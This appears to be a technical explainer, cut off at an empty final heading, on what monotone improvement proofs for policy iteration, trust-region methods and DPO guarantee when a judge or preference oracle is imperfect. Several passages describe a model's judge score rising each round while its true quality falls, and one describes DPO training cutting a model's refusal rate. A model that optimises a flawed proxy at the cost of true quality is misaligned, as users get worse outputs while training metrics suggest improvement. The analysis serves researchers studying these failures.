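# What monotone improvement guarantees promise when the preference oracle is imperfect

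## What a monotone improvement guarantee claims and what to ask of it

A monotone improvement guarantee is a mathematical proof that each round of a training method leaves a model at least as good as before, by some stated measure. Such proofs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Researchers now also use them in language model training, where the reward often comes from comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses and picks the better one, developers adjust the model toward the winners, and the next round starts from the adjusted model.

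Papers use "monotonic improvement" for different claims, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a method needs to check what has been proved. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "formal monotonic improvement guarantee" for an inequality about expected reward. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "monotonic improvement" to mean that a new model wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous one. *J-Zero* (2026), which describes a system whose parts set tasks, solve them and judge the solutions, uses "improves monotonically" to describe measured benchmark scores over ten rounds. That is a fairly good result, since two rival methods peaked at round 2 and then declined. But a proof, unlike a measurement, also covers rounds that nobody has run yet, as long as its assumptions hold.

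### The vocabulary, on one small example

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the chatbot gives each possible response a probability. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a response is. Suppose one round of training changes the chatbot's old policy to a new one as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Old policy | New policy | Advantage under the old policy |
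|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.35 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.65 |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

The *target objective*, V(π), is the average true quality of the policy's answers, which the designer wants to raise. It is 0.65 for the old policy and 0.75 for the new one. An answer's *advantage* is how much better it is than the current policy's average behaviour in the same situation, so "Canberra" has an advantage of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, defined the *policy advantage* of a new policy as the average advantage of its actions over the situations the old policy visits. In this example, the policy advantage is 0.7 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.65 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.10.

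Two measures describe how far the policy moved. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which equals the share of probability that moved. Here it is 0.1. *KL divergence* is the average of ln(old probability/new probability), weighted by the old probabilities. Here it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.029. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence, so limiting KL divergence also limits total variation.

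Developers have no column of true qualities. Proofs about comparisons instead assume a *preference oracle*, which gives the exact probability that one response is preferred to another, say 0.95 for "Canberra" over "Sydney". The *win rate* of one policy against another is the probability that the oracle picks a response from the first over a response from the second. In an actual training run, a *judge* replaces the oracle. The judge can be a language model with grading instructions, a reward model fitted to past human choices, or a program that checks answers. The average score from the judge is the *proxy objective*. If the judge gives "Sydney" 0.8 because the answer sounds confident, the proxy objective differs from the target objective for this chatbot.

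### The shape the proofs share

The best-known proofs end in an inequality of this form:

$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} \;-\; C \cdot D(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})^2$$

The estimated gain comes from the *surrogate objective*, an estimate of the new policy's value that uses only data gathered under the old policy. D is a distance between the two policies, usually the largest total variation in any situation. C is a constant that grows with the length of the task and the size of the rewards or advantages. Kakade and Langford proved an early version of the guarantee for one restricted kind of update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended it to policies in general, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derived it again for language models.

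The penalty is unnecessary on the Australian question because the whole answer counts as one action, so the estimated gain of 0.10 is exactly the true gain. The estimate can be wrong when one choice affects the next. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so a new policy that opens more answers with "Step 1" also has to continue more answers that begin that way, and the old data contain few of those. The estimate goes wrong only when the new policy makes a different choice in situations that the old policy reached less often. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference in choices and the difference in situations separately, then multiplies the two bounds. Each grows with the distance moved, which is why the penalty depends on the square of that distance.

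If the new policy equals the old one, the estimated gain and the penalty are both zero, so the right-hand side of this inequality is zero too. A method that picks the policy with the largest right-hand side therefore reaches a value of at least zero, and the true gain is at least that large. Schulman and colleagues use this argument to conclude that the objective never falls from one round to the next.

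The argument holds whatever the reward measures. If a judge's score replaces true quality, the same algebra proves that the judge's average score rises.

### Four claims that share a name

A designer wants a guarantee that the target objective rises. The theorems of Kakade and Langford and of Schulman and colleagues provide this, provided that the reward in the proof is the true quality. Schulman and colleagues tested their method on simulated swimming and walking and on Atari games, where the condition is close to true by construction because the game score is what the player is supposed to raise. No one has such a score for helpful or honest conversation.

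When a judge supplies the preferences, the same theorems establish only that the proxy objective rises. Suppose the judge scores "Canberra" 1, "Sydney" 0.8 and "I don't know" 0.1. A round that changes every "I don't know" to "Sydney" raises the old policy's proxy objective from 0.85 to 0.92 but lowers its target objective from 0.65 to 0.60. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) is about this kind of drift in models trained by self-play against a language-model judge with no reference answers.

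Rosset and colleagues instead prove a guarantee about win rates. The ideal update in their method would give a model that beats its predecessor at least half the time, and by a computable margin above half if the policy changed at all. They have good reason to use win rates, because a single quality score cannot represent *intransitive preferences* (B beats A, C beats B, A beats C) and a win rate doesn't need one. But a win rate measures only how often the new model is better, not by how much. For example, an old model's responses might all have quality 0.7, while a new model's have quality 0.8 in 60% of cases and 0.1 in the other 40%. If the oracle always picks the better response, the new model wins 60% of comparisons, even though average quality has dropped from 0.7 to 0.52.

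The remaining claim, which concerns a single comparison rather than a whole round, is that training on "this response is better than that one" makes the preferred response more probable. This is false in general for the most common methods, although most people would assume it without proof.

### What training on a comparison does to the preferred response

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), without a separate reward model. It scores each response by how much its probability has grown relative to a frozen reference copy of the model, $s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, and adjusts the model to lower the loss $-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$. Here σ is the S-shaped function that converts a score gap into a choice probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard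 assumption in preference learning.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose the preferred response starts at probability 0.20 and the rejected one at 0.10, and training lowers them to 0.10 and 0.01. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 10 and the loss has fallen, yet the preferred response is half as likely as before. The remaining 0.19 of probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that DPO guarantees only a relative improvement, and that probability can move to other outputs, particularly those that were likely at the start.

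Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, worked out what does hold. They start from a model whose parameters sit at a strict local minimum of the loss, so that any small change to them makes the loss worse. They add one comparison, "y beats z", with a very small weight ε, and let the parameters settle into the new minimum nearby. The score gap then changes by

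$$\Delta(s_y - s_z) = -\varepsilon \, \ell' \, g^{\top} H^{-1} g + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss on the added comparison, $g$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the existing data. A wider gap means a lower loss, so $\ell'$ is negative. At a strict minimum of the kind they assume, $H$ is positive definite, which makes $g^{\top} H^{-1} g$ positive unless $g$ is zero. The change in the gap is therefore positive. Bareilles and colleagues call this property *local pairwise monotonicity*, and it covers DPO and a broad family of related methods. One exception is IPO, a variant that pulls the gap toward a fixed value and can therefore shrink a gap that is already wide.

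This guarantee is real but narrow, because it covers only an exact minimum, which a large training run may never reach, and an infinitesimal weight. Bareilles and colleagues argue that the restriction on weight is close to practice, because one comparison among very many carries little weight. They can drop that restriction when the loss is convex, as it typically is if scores are a linear function of the parameters, but a neural network's scores are not linear in its parameters.

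The stronger properties mostly fail. For the preferred response's own score to be sure to rise, Bareilles and colleagues give a sufficient condition on a matrix with one row and one column for every possible response, and they judge it "highly unlikely" that any language model meets it. For a single gradient step the condition is easier to read. The score of $y$ rises if

$$\lVert \nabla s_y \rVert^2 > \nabla s_y \cdot \nabla s_z,$$

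so the danger lies in pairs where raising one response's score would raise the other's as well. They also ran DPO on six Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and recorded scores before and after each step. The preferred response's score sometimes fell and the rejected one's sometimes rose. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) gives conditions under which a model can carry preferences over to new responses and still behave monotonically, but for models that are linear in fixed features of the responses.

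Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, derived nearly the same condition in a different way. Their score for problem pairs has the same algebraic form as the inequality above, with sums of the model's internal vectors in place of the gradients, and a high score means the two responses are too similar. They call the drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. It is benign when the probability moves to a response with much the same meaning, but the probability can also move to a response with the opposite meaning. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its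 refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores from the training data prevented the drop.

How common the effect is depends on the setup. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained the same Llama model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later epoch. With a smaller model and a different dataset, the figure was 35.57%. They also had GPT-4 compare the model trained on the Reddit data with its starting point. The trained model's win rate was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. More training on the same comparisons therefore made the model worse than its starting point in GPT-4's judgment, even though DPO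 is designed to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected summaries in every pair.

### Questions to put to any claim

Kakade and Langford asked three questions about an improvement method: whether some performance measure is guaranteed to improve at every step, how hard it is to verify that an update improves it, and what level of performance the method reaches after a reasonable number of updates. We need to ask a few more questions when the method involves judges and language models.

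1. Which quantity rises? It may be the target objective, the proxy objective, a win rate against the last model or the score gap within one pair. The left-hand side of the theorem is the place to look, since abstracts tend to say only "improvement".

2. Who measures it? The theory of Rosset and colleagues assumes exact preference probabilities, while their practical version asks GPT-4. Their main result is a rise from 7% to 33% in win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that also uses a GPT-4 judge. They point out that its win rates correlate at 0.93 to 0.98 with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote, so the result is not empty. Still, a correlation across many models may not hold for one that learned from GPT-4's own choices.

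3. What must be exact? Schulman and colleagues assume exact advantages in their proof. Their practical algorithm estimates these from samples and limits the average KL divergence where the theory needs the maximum. They state openly that it departs from the theory, and report only that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". For Rosset and colleagues, the trained model has to come close to an ideal update that no one can compute directly.

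4. How large a step does the proof allow? With the penalty from their own theorem, Schulman and colleagues note, the steps would be very small. For responses of 4,096 tokens, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical penalty can reach 1,677 when the largest possible reward is 1, even though the policy has barely moved at any single token. That is a *vacuous bound*, one so loose that it excludes no possible outcome.

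5. Do the gains add up over rounds? If the quantity is V(π), they do, because every round raises or keeps the same number. The total may still be tiny. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which gradient ascent never lowers the objective and yet sits on a plateau for millions of time steps, because the policy almost stops visiting the state where it has most to learn. Win rates need not add up at all. When preferences run in a circle, a model can beat its predecessor three rounds in a row and end up as the model it was at the start.

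## Checking a claim from conservative policy iteration

Conservative policy iteration is a training algorithm that proposes a new policy, tests it on fresh data and then moves the current policy a small part of the way toward it. Kakade and Langford proved that every such move raises the policy's value, except with a small probability that the user sets in advance. Their proof is a good first one to check because the algorithm includes the test, so anyone can see what the test has to measure.

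At each step of a task with many steps, the policy is in some *state*, takes an action and receives a reward between 0 and R. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the *discount factor*. At γ = 0.9, about two thirds of the weight falls on the first ten steps. Kakade and Langford multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ so that values also lie between 0 and R. The worked numbers below use R = 1 and γ = 0.9, except in examples taken from others.

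### Why a greedy update can lose value

The older method, policy iteration, estimates how good each action is under the current policy and then switches every state to the action with the highest estimate. With exact estimates this never makes the policy worse. But suppose the estimated value of each state may be wrong by up to ε. The greedy update can then prefer an action that leads to an overrated state over one that leads to an underrated state, and lose up to 2γε in a single step. It can repeat the mistake at every later step, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1−γ). The guarantee that remains is

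$$V_{\pi'}(s) \;\ge\; V_\pi(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to 18 times the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.9, and if the error is above about 0.056, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, give an example small enough to check by hand. In two of its three states, a policy can "stay" for a reward of −1 or "jump" for −2 to a third state, where the reward is −10 at every step forever. Without the factor 1 − γ, always staying is worth −10 and jumping is worth −92. The current policy always stays. A standard method of fitting values to this policy's data gets the value of staying exactly right. But the fitted formula has only one adjustable number, so the value of staying determines the value of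 jumping, which comes out at −5. The greedy update therefore jumps, and the policy's value falls from −10 to −92, even though the fit had no error on the data.

Large updates also make the next round less reliable. The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* attribute this to an abrupt change in which states the policy visits. Each fit is accurate mainly on the states the current policy visits, so when the new policy visits different ones, the algorithm can end up alternating between the two policies without improving.

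### The performance difference lemma

To do better, Kakade and Langford start from an exact formula for the difference in value between any two policies:

$$V_\mu(\pi') - V_\mu(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi'},\; a \sim \pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Here $V_\mu$ is the value averaged over starting states drawn from a distribution μ, $d_{\pi'}$ is the discounted mix of states that the new policy π′ visits from those starts, and $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of an action under the old policy π. If the new policy's actions have an average advantage of 0.01, its value is 0.1 higher than the old policy's.

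The proof uses the fact that, on average, the reward for one step (times 1 − γ) equals the advantage of the action taken, plus the old policy's value in the current state, minus γ times its value in the next state. We sum this along a run of the new policy, with the usual discounting. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and leave the old policy's value at the start plus the discounted sum of advantages.

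This result, the *performance difference lemma*, is exact and has no penalty term. However, it averages over the states that the *new* policy visits, and nobody has data on those before running it. The policy advantage, written $\mathbb{A}$, averages over the old policy's states instead, which developers can sample. An improvement proof has to bound the error from using the second average in place of the first.

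### The mixture update and its guarantee

Kakade and Langford limit it by changing the policy only slightly:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a;s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a;s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a;s).$$

At each step the new policy follows the proposal π′ with probability α and otherwise acts as before. Let M be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the proposal has in any single state. (The paper writes ε for this and also for the chooser's slack, which appears below as κ.) The theorem states that for every α between 0 and 1,

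$$V_\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V_\mu(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The proof depends on the probability that the new policy has already taken an action from the proposal. The old policy's actions have an average advantage of zero by definition, so at each step only the share α of actions that come from the proposal contributes to the new policy's average advantage. The probability that none of the first t actions came from the proposal is (1−α)^t. In that case, the states have the same distribution as under the old policy, so the policy advantage is the right average to use. Otherwise, with probability 1 − (1−α)^t, the new policy could be in any state, so the proof uses the worst case, in which the proposal's average advantage differs from the policy advantage by 2M. Adding up these worst cases over all steps, with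 discounting, gives the penalty.

With α = 0.0025, the chance of having left the old path is about 2.5% after ten steps and 22% after a hundred. After a hundred steps, discounting reduces a step's weight to less than 0.00003, so the later uncertainty hardly matters.

Nobody knows M in advance, but it can't exceed R. Putting R in its place and rounding the other terms in the safe direction gives a simpler bound, which is largest at

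$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R}, \qquad \text{with a guaranteed gain of } \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

For a policy advantage of 0.1, α is 0.0025. The estimated gain is also 0.0025, and the penalty is half of that, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. Even a proposal with the largest possible policy advantage, 1, would have an α of only 0.025. When M is 1, switching fully to the proposal with advantage 0.1 would give a vacuous lower bound of −17.

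These steps are very small, but the theorem's bound is already tight. According to Kakade and Langford, a two-state example, which they don't print, reaches the bound for every α. Guaranteeing a larger step therefore requires knowing more about the proposal than $\mathbb{A}$ and M.

### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm gets its proposed policies from what Kakade and Langford call a *greedy policy chooser*. They assume that each proposal's policy advantage is within κ of the best that any policy could have.

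1. Ask the chooser for a proposal π′.
2. Estimate the proposal's policy advantage to within κ/3, using fresh trajectories (complete runs) that start in states drawn from μ.
3. If the estimate is below 2κ/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, update with α = (1−γ)(estimate − κ/3)/(4R) and go back to step 1.

If an estimate is at least 2κ/3 and accurate to within κ/3, the true policy advantage is at least κ/3, so every update raises the value by at least κ²/(72R). Since the value can't exceed R, the algorithm stops within 72R²/κ² calls to the chooser. With κ = 0.05, that is up to 28,800 calls, and the smallest guaranteed gain per update is about 0.000035. When the algorithm stops, the last proposal's true advantage is below κ, so no policy has an advantage of 2κ = 0.10 or more on the states the final policy visits.

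Step 2 estimates the policy advantage by averaging the results of many runs. Each run starts in a state drawn from μ and follows the current policy, halting at each step with probability 1 − γ. In the state where it halts, it takes an action chosen uniformly at random, then resumes the current policy and records the total reward. The result of the run is that reward multiplied by the number of actions and by the proposal's probability of choosing that action minus the current policy's.

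With two actions, κ = 0.05 and a 5% chance of an error anywhere in the run, the inequality in the paper's main text requires about 1.6 million trajectories per round. A constant in the appendix would halve this figure, but it doesn't follow from that inequality. The number of trajectories grows with the square of the number of actions, so this estimator would be impractical for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Drawing the test actions from the two policies would remove the squared factor.

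In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested the algorithm on a small gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares. The algorithm needed more trajectories to make a single change than their plots could show. They argue that the analysis was meant to show how the method scales to large problems, not to guarantee safety in practice. That seems fair, so a developer who cites this theorem for a real training run should be able to say how many trajectories went into each test. A few thousand would be too few for the theorem to cover the run.

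### A poor chooser is safe, a biased evaluator is not

The proof has very different requirements for its two imperfect components. The chooser can be almost any method, including a regression model or a direct search over policies. A regression model meets the chooser's slack of κ if its error, measured at the worst action in each state, is below κ/2 *on average* over the states that the current policy visits. This is a weaker requirement than the greedy update's, which was a small error in every state.

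A chooser that misses even this target does not make the policy worse, because its proposal still has to pass the test. In the example with "stay" and "jump", suppose the chooser greedily proposes jumping everywhere. The test starts in one of the first two states and picks one of the two actions at random. Trials that stay give 2 × (−10) × (0 − 1) = 20, and trials that jump give 2 × (−92) × (1 − 0) = −184. The average is −82, so the algorithm stops and keeps the old policy. (The theorem requires rewards of zero or more, but adding 10 to every reward leaves this average unchanged.) Only the theorem's conclusion about the quality of the final policy depends on the chooser. A bad chooser can make the algorithm stop too early, but the bound on the number of calls and the gain from each update still hold.

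The requirements on the evaluator in step 2 are much stricter. It may be noisy, since more trajectories can reduce the noise to any level, but the trajectories must also be fresh. Thomas and colleagues explain why using a test that wrongly approves a bad policy with probability δ. If a developer runs the test on two candidate policies with the same data and keeps whichever passes, the chance of a mistake can reach 2δ. Searching over thousands of candidates makes the problem far worse. They therefore use one fifth of their data to find a single candidate and the rest to test it once.

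Sampling more trajectories doesn't reduce bias. Kakade and Langford allow the estimate a bias of up to κ/6 because real trajectories must end and so miss a little of the later reward, which longer trajectories fix. They need no allowance for wrong rewards, because in their setting the environment supplies the true reward. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) says that both its own method and conservative policy iteration can fail to improve the policy if the error in evaluating it is very large, but that enough sampled runs keep the error under control. This works for sampling error, but if a judge supplies the rewards, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the judge's rewards, including any errors in them.

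Suppose a proposal has a true policy advantage of −0.02, and the judge overrates the proposal's changes by 0.06. With κ = 0.05 and no sampling noise at all, the round goes like this:

| Quantity | By the judge's reward | By the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advantage | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Threshold for an update (2κ/3) | 0.033, passed | 0.033, failed |
| Step size α | 0.00058 | no step |
| Change in value from the judge's step | at least +0.00007 | about −0.0001 |

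The loss in the last row is certain, because the proof's worst-case argument also gives an upper limit on the true change, and with these numbers that limit is negative even for M = 1. Small steps don't help, since they slow the decline by as much as they would slow an improvement. A thousand rounds like this one would lower the true value by about 0.12 while the judge's average score rose in every round.

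If every other error is as bad as the proof allows, a harmful proposal can pass once the judge's bias exceeds κ/3, or about 0.017 here. If the other errors are zero, the threshold is 2κ/3. Bias here means error in the *policy advantage*, which is a difference between two policies. A judge that adds 0.2 to every reward does no damage because it changes no advantage, but one that adds 0.2 only to confident answers inflates the advantage of any proposal that makes more answers confident.

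A designer who knows that this bias never exceeds some number b can restore the guarantee by adding b to the threshold and subtracting it from the estimate when setting α. Each update that passes then has a true advantage of at least κ/3 again, but the algorithm stops sooner. With b = 0.06 and κ = 0.05, it may stop while some policy still has a true advantage of almost 0.22, compared with 0.10 for an unbiased test. Finding b is harder. The bound has to hold for the proposals that the chooser actually makes, and the judge's average error on ordinary responses is not a substitute, because a chooser that looks for high scores will tend to find proposals that the judge scores too high.

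### Which starting states the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees improvement in $V_\mu$, where μ is a *restart distribution* that the designer picks. In use, the policy may meet a different mix of starting states, which Kakade and Langford call D. They separate the two because data collected from D may contain no reward to learn from. In one of their examples, a policy moves along a chain of 50 states toward a goal, and two of the three actions lead backwards. A policy that acts at random from the far end needs around 10^15 steps to reach the goal. Restarts spread along the chain solve this problem. Restarts are easy with language models, since a developer can begin from any prompt or half-written answer.

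But an update can raise $V_\mu$ while lowering $V_D$. Suppose 90% of the training prompts are hard mathematics and 10% are everyday questions, while real users ask for the opposite mix. An update that gains 0.01 on mathematics and loses 0.02 on everyday questions raises the average over training prompts by 0.007 and lowers the average for users by 0.017. Kakade and Langford conclude that in general not every update can improve both averages. They suggest mixing some of D into the restarts, which allows improvement on D but doesn't guarantee it.

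Setting μ equal to D would make the guarantee cover real use directly, but the algorithm might then stop at a poor policy. Their bound on the final result shows why. If no policy has an advantage of 2κ or more when the algorithm stops, then

$$V_D(\pi^*) - V_D(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{d_{\pi,\mu}(s)},$$

where π* is an optimal policy. The ratio compares how often the optimal policy visits a state, from real starts, with how often the final policy visits it from the restarts. It is at least 1 and becomes enormous if the final policy almost never reaches a state that the optimal one uses. This is a bound on the distance from the best possible policy at the end, and it doesn't rule out falls in $V_D$ along the way.

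The guarantee that each update helps is much stronger than the guarantee about the final policy. With κ = 0.05, the bound is at least 0.10/0.1 = 1, the entire range of values, so the inequality gives no information about the final policy that the 28,800 calls produce. Even with a perfect ratio of 1, lowering the bound to 0.1 would require κ = 0.005 and raise the limit on calls to 2.88 million.

### Larger steps from a tighter bound

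Later researchers kept the mixture update and looked for bigger steps. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, choose each new policy to maximize a lower bound on the improvement and stop when they find none that improves. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, an extended version, tightened the bound further. The 2002 step size assumes that the proposal could differ completely from the current policy and that its advantages could take the most extreme values. Metelli's group measure both. Let c be the average change in the policy, summed over actions in each state and averaged over the states visited (at most 2), and let w be the gap between the proposal's best and worst average advantage in any state (also at most 2 when R = 1). Whenever the resulting α is no more than 1, their rule is

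$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{\gamma\, c\, w}, \qquad \text{with a guaranteed gain of } \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{2\gamma\, c\, w}$$

in the units used here. For a policy advantage of 0.1 with c = 0.5 and w = 0.4, α is 0.056 and the guaranteed gain 0.028, both about 22 times the earlier figures. If c and w take their largest values, the advantage over the 2002 rule nearly disappears.

The larger step requires knowing w, and Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities in their tighter bound are typically unknown. Underestimating w makes the step too large. The rule also depends on the reward, as the original does. If a judge overrates a proposal, $\mathbb{A}$ rises, and the resulting step is 22 times as long as it would be under the original rule.

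### When a fitted formula replaces the table of values

In small problems, an algorithm can store a value for each state and action in a table. Larger problems need *function approximation*, in which a formula or neural network estimates the values from limited data. Eshwar and colleagues argue that the guarantees of conservative and safe policy iteration then often fail, because they require accurate values for essentially every state and action. This fairly describes algorithms that use a fitted value function in place of sampled returns. It doesn't apply to the 2002 algorithm as written, which uses fitted values only to make proposals and tests them by sampling real returns. But almost nobody can collect that many samples, so the problem Eshwar and colleagues address is real.

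Their solution is to compute values that are wrong in a known direction. For a policy π, let $T_\pi f$ be the immediate reward plus γ times the average of the estimate f at the next step. Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration, picks a new estimate f that satisfies

$$T_\pi f \;\ge\; f \;\ge\; f_{\text{previous}}$$

for every state and action, and among those takes the one farthest from the previous estimate. The left-hand inequality makes f a floor under the true values. Applying $T_\pi$ again and again can only raise f, and the repeated application converges to the true values of π, so f must lie at or below them. The right-hand inequality keeps the floor from falling. The policy then switches to the actions that look best under f, and Eshwar and colleagues prove that the floor remains valid for the new policy. A conservative variant uses a mixture step instead of a full switch.

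"Monotone" in the title therefore refers to the floor. The policy's true value can still fall between rounds, as stated in the paper's appendix. For example, a drop in true value from 0.50 to 0.42 is consistent with the theorem if the floor rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The per-step bound for the conservative variant has the same feature, because its left-hand side is the new policy's true value minus the old policy's *floor*. The paper uses the floor because the old policy's true value isn't available under function approximation, so a comparison with the floor is the one it can certify. This guarantee is useful to someone who needs a minimum level of performance, but it doesn't ensure that the latest model is better than the one before.

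The floor can also get stuck. In the "stay" and "jump" example, the method starts with an estimate of −57.5 for staying. The estimate can't rise without violating the requirement at the third state, or fall because the floor must never fall, so nothing changes. The policy keeps staying, which avoids the fall to −92. Eshwar and colleagues present such stagnation as a tradeoff for reliability rather than a defect. It seems to do little harm in their example because staying is already the best policy, but the theorem doesn't prevent the method from getting stuck at a bad one.

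The paper also proves a rate of convergence for the conservative variant. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, values reach at most 10 (without the factor 1 − γ), so the bound is vacuous when either of its two parts exceeds 10. Assuming that training visits every state and action the optimal policy uses at least 1% of the time, the part that shrinks with training falls below 10 only after about 29 million rounds. The other part never shrinks, and it is below 10 only if the formula can match the true values to within about 0.0000004.

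The experiments are more encouraging than the rate. On an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, Reliable Policy Iteration had the best average final performance over 100 runs, even though the older conservative methods estimated the true values more accurately. It also came first on a 50-state chain with rewards in only two places, where conservative policy iteration learned very slowly. The reported chain result uses the best of ten random sets of features. In both experiments, the algorithms had the exact rewards and transition probabilities, as the theory requires, so the experiments don't test what happens when the rewards come from a flawed source. In that case, the floor would be a lower bound on the judge's values, and the true values could fall below it.

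Eshwar and colleagues also built a neural network version and compared it with a standard method, DDPG, on five simulated robots. Its average score was higher on all five, for example 320 against 200 on a walking task, although the difference on a four-legged robot (208 against 183) was well within the spread between runs. This version drops the requirement that the floor never falls and replaces the other requirement with a penalty, adjusted so that about 75% of recent samples satisfy the inequality. The estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, but the theorem needs the inequality to hold everywhere, so these scores support the training method but not its guarantee.

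## Checking a claim from trust-region methods

The guarantee for conservative policy iteration covers only mixtures of an old policy and a proposed one. A gradient step on a neural network changes all its probabilities, so the result is rarely such a mixture. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any two policies that stay close together. Researchers call the neighbourhood in which the old data still give reliable estimates a *trust region*.

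Schulman and colleagues sum discounted rewards without Kakade and Langford's factor of 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values therefore range from 0 to 100.

### Deriving the bound

By the performance difference lemma, the value of a new policy π′ equals V(π) plus the discounted sum of its average advantages over the states that π′ visits. The surrogate objective takes the same sum over the states that the old policy visits:

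$$L(\pi') = V(\pi) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\big[\bar A(s_t)\big], \qquad \bar A(s) = \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The proof bounds the gap between V(π′) and L(π′) in four steps.

1. Run both policies side by side on shared random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In any one state, they then agree with probability at least 1 − α.
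2. As in the proof for mixtures, the probability that they are in different states after t steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)^t.
3. The new policy's average advantage in a state comes only from the probability that it moved, so it lies between −2α$A_{\max}$ and 2α$A_{\max}$. Two different states can differ by twice that, or 4α$A_{\max}$.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, then add up over time with discounting. The total is at most 4γ$A_{\max}$α²/(1 − γ)².

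The result is

$$V(\pi') \;\ge\; L(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Schulman and colleagues then replace α² with the largest KL divergence in any state, which is at least as large as α². Their theoretical algorithm picks the policy that maximizes the surrogate objective minus the resulting penalty.

An appendix of the same paper states the theorem with a constant of 2 in place of 4, as does the version that Qi and colleagues quote, but 2 is too low. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward +1, which leads to room X, and one with reward −1, which leads to room Y. In either room, it chooses between the same two actions with the same probabilities, and this repeats forever. A new policy shifts 0.1 of the probability toward the +1 action at the start and in room Y, but toward the −1 action in room X. With γ = 0.1, the surrogate gain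 is 0.2 and the true gain is 0.1956, because the new policy ends up in room X more often. The bound with a 4 correctly guarantees a gain of at least 0.1951, while the bound with a 2 guarantees at least 0.1975, which is false. The appendix proof loses a factor of 2 by treating the total change in action probabilities as at most α, when it can be 2α. If the penalty is in KL divergence, though, a 2 is correct, because Pinsker's inequality bounds α² by half the KL divergence.

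### How far the guarantee lets a policy move

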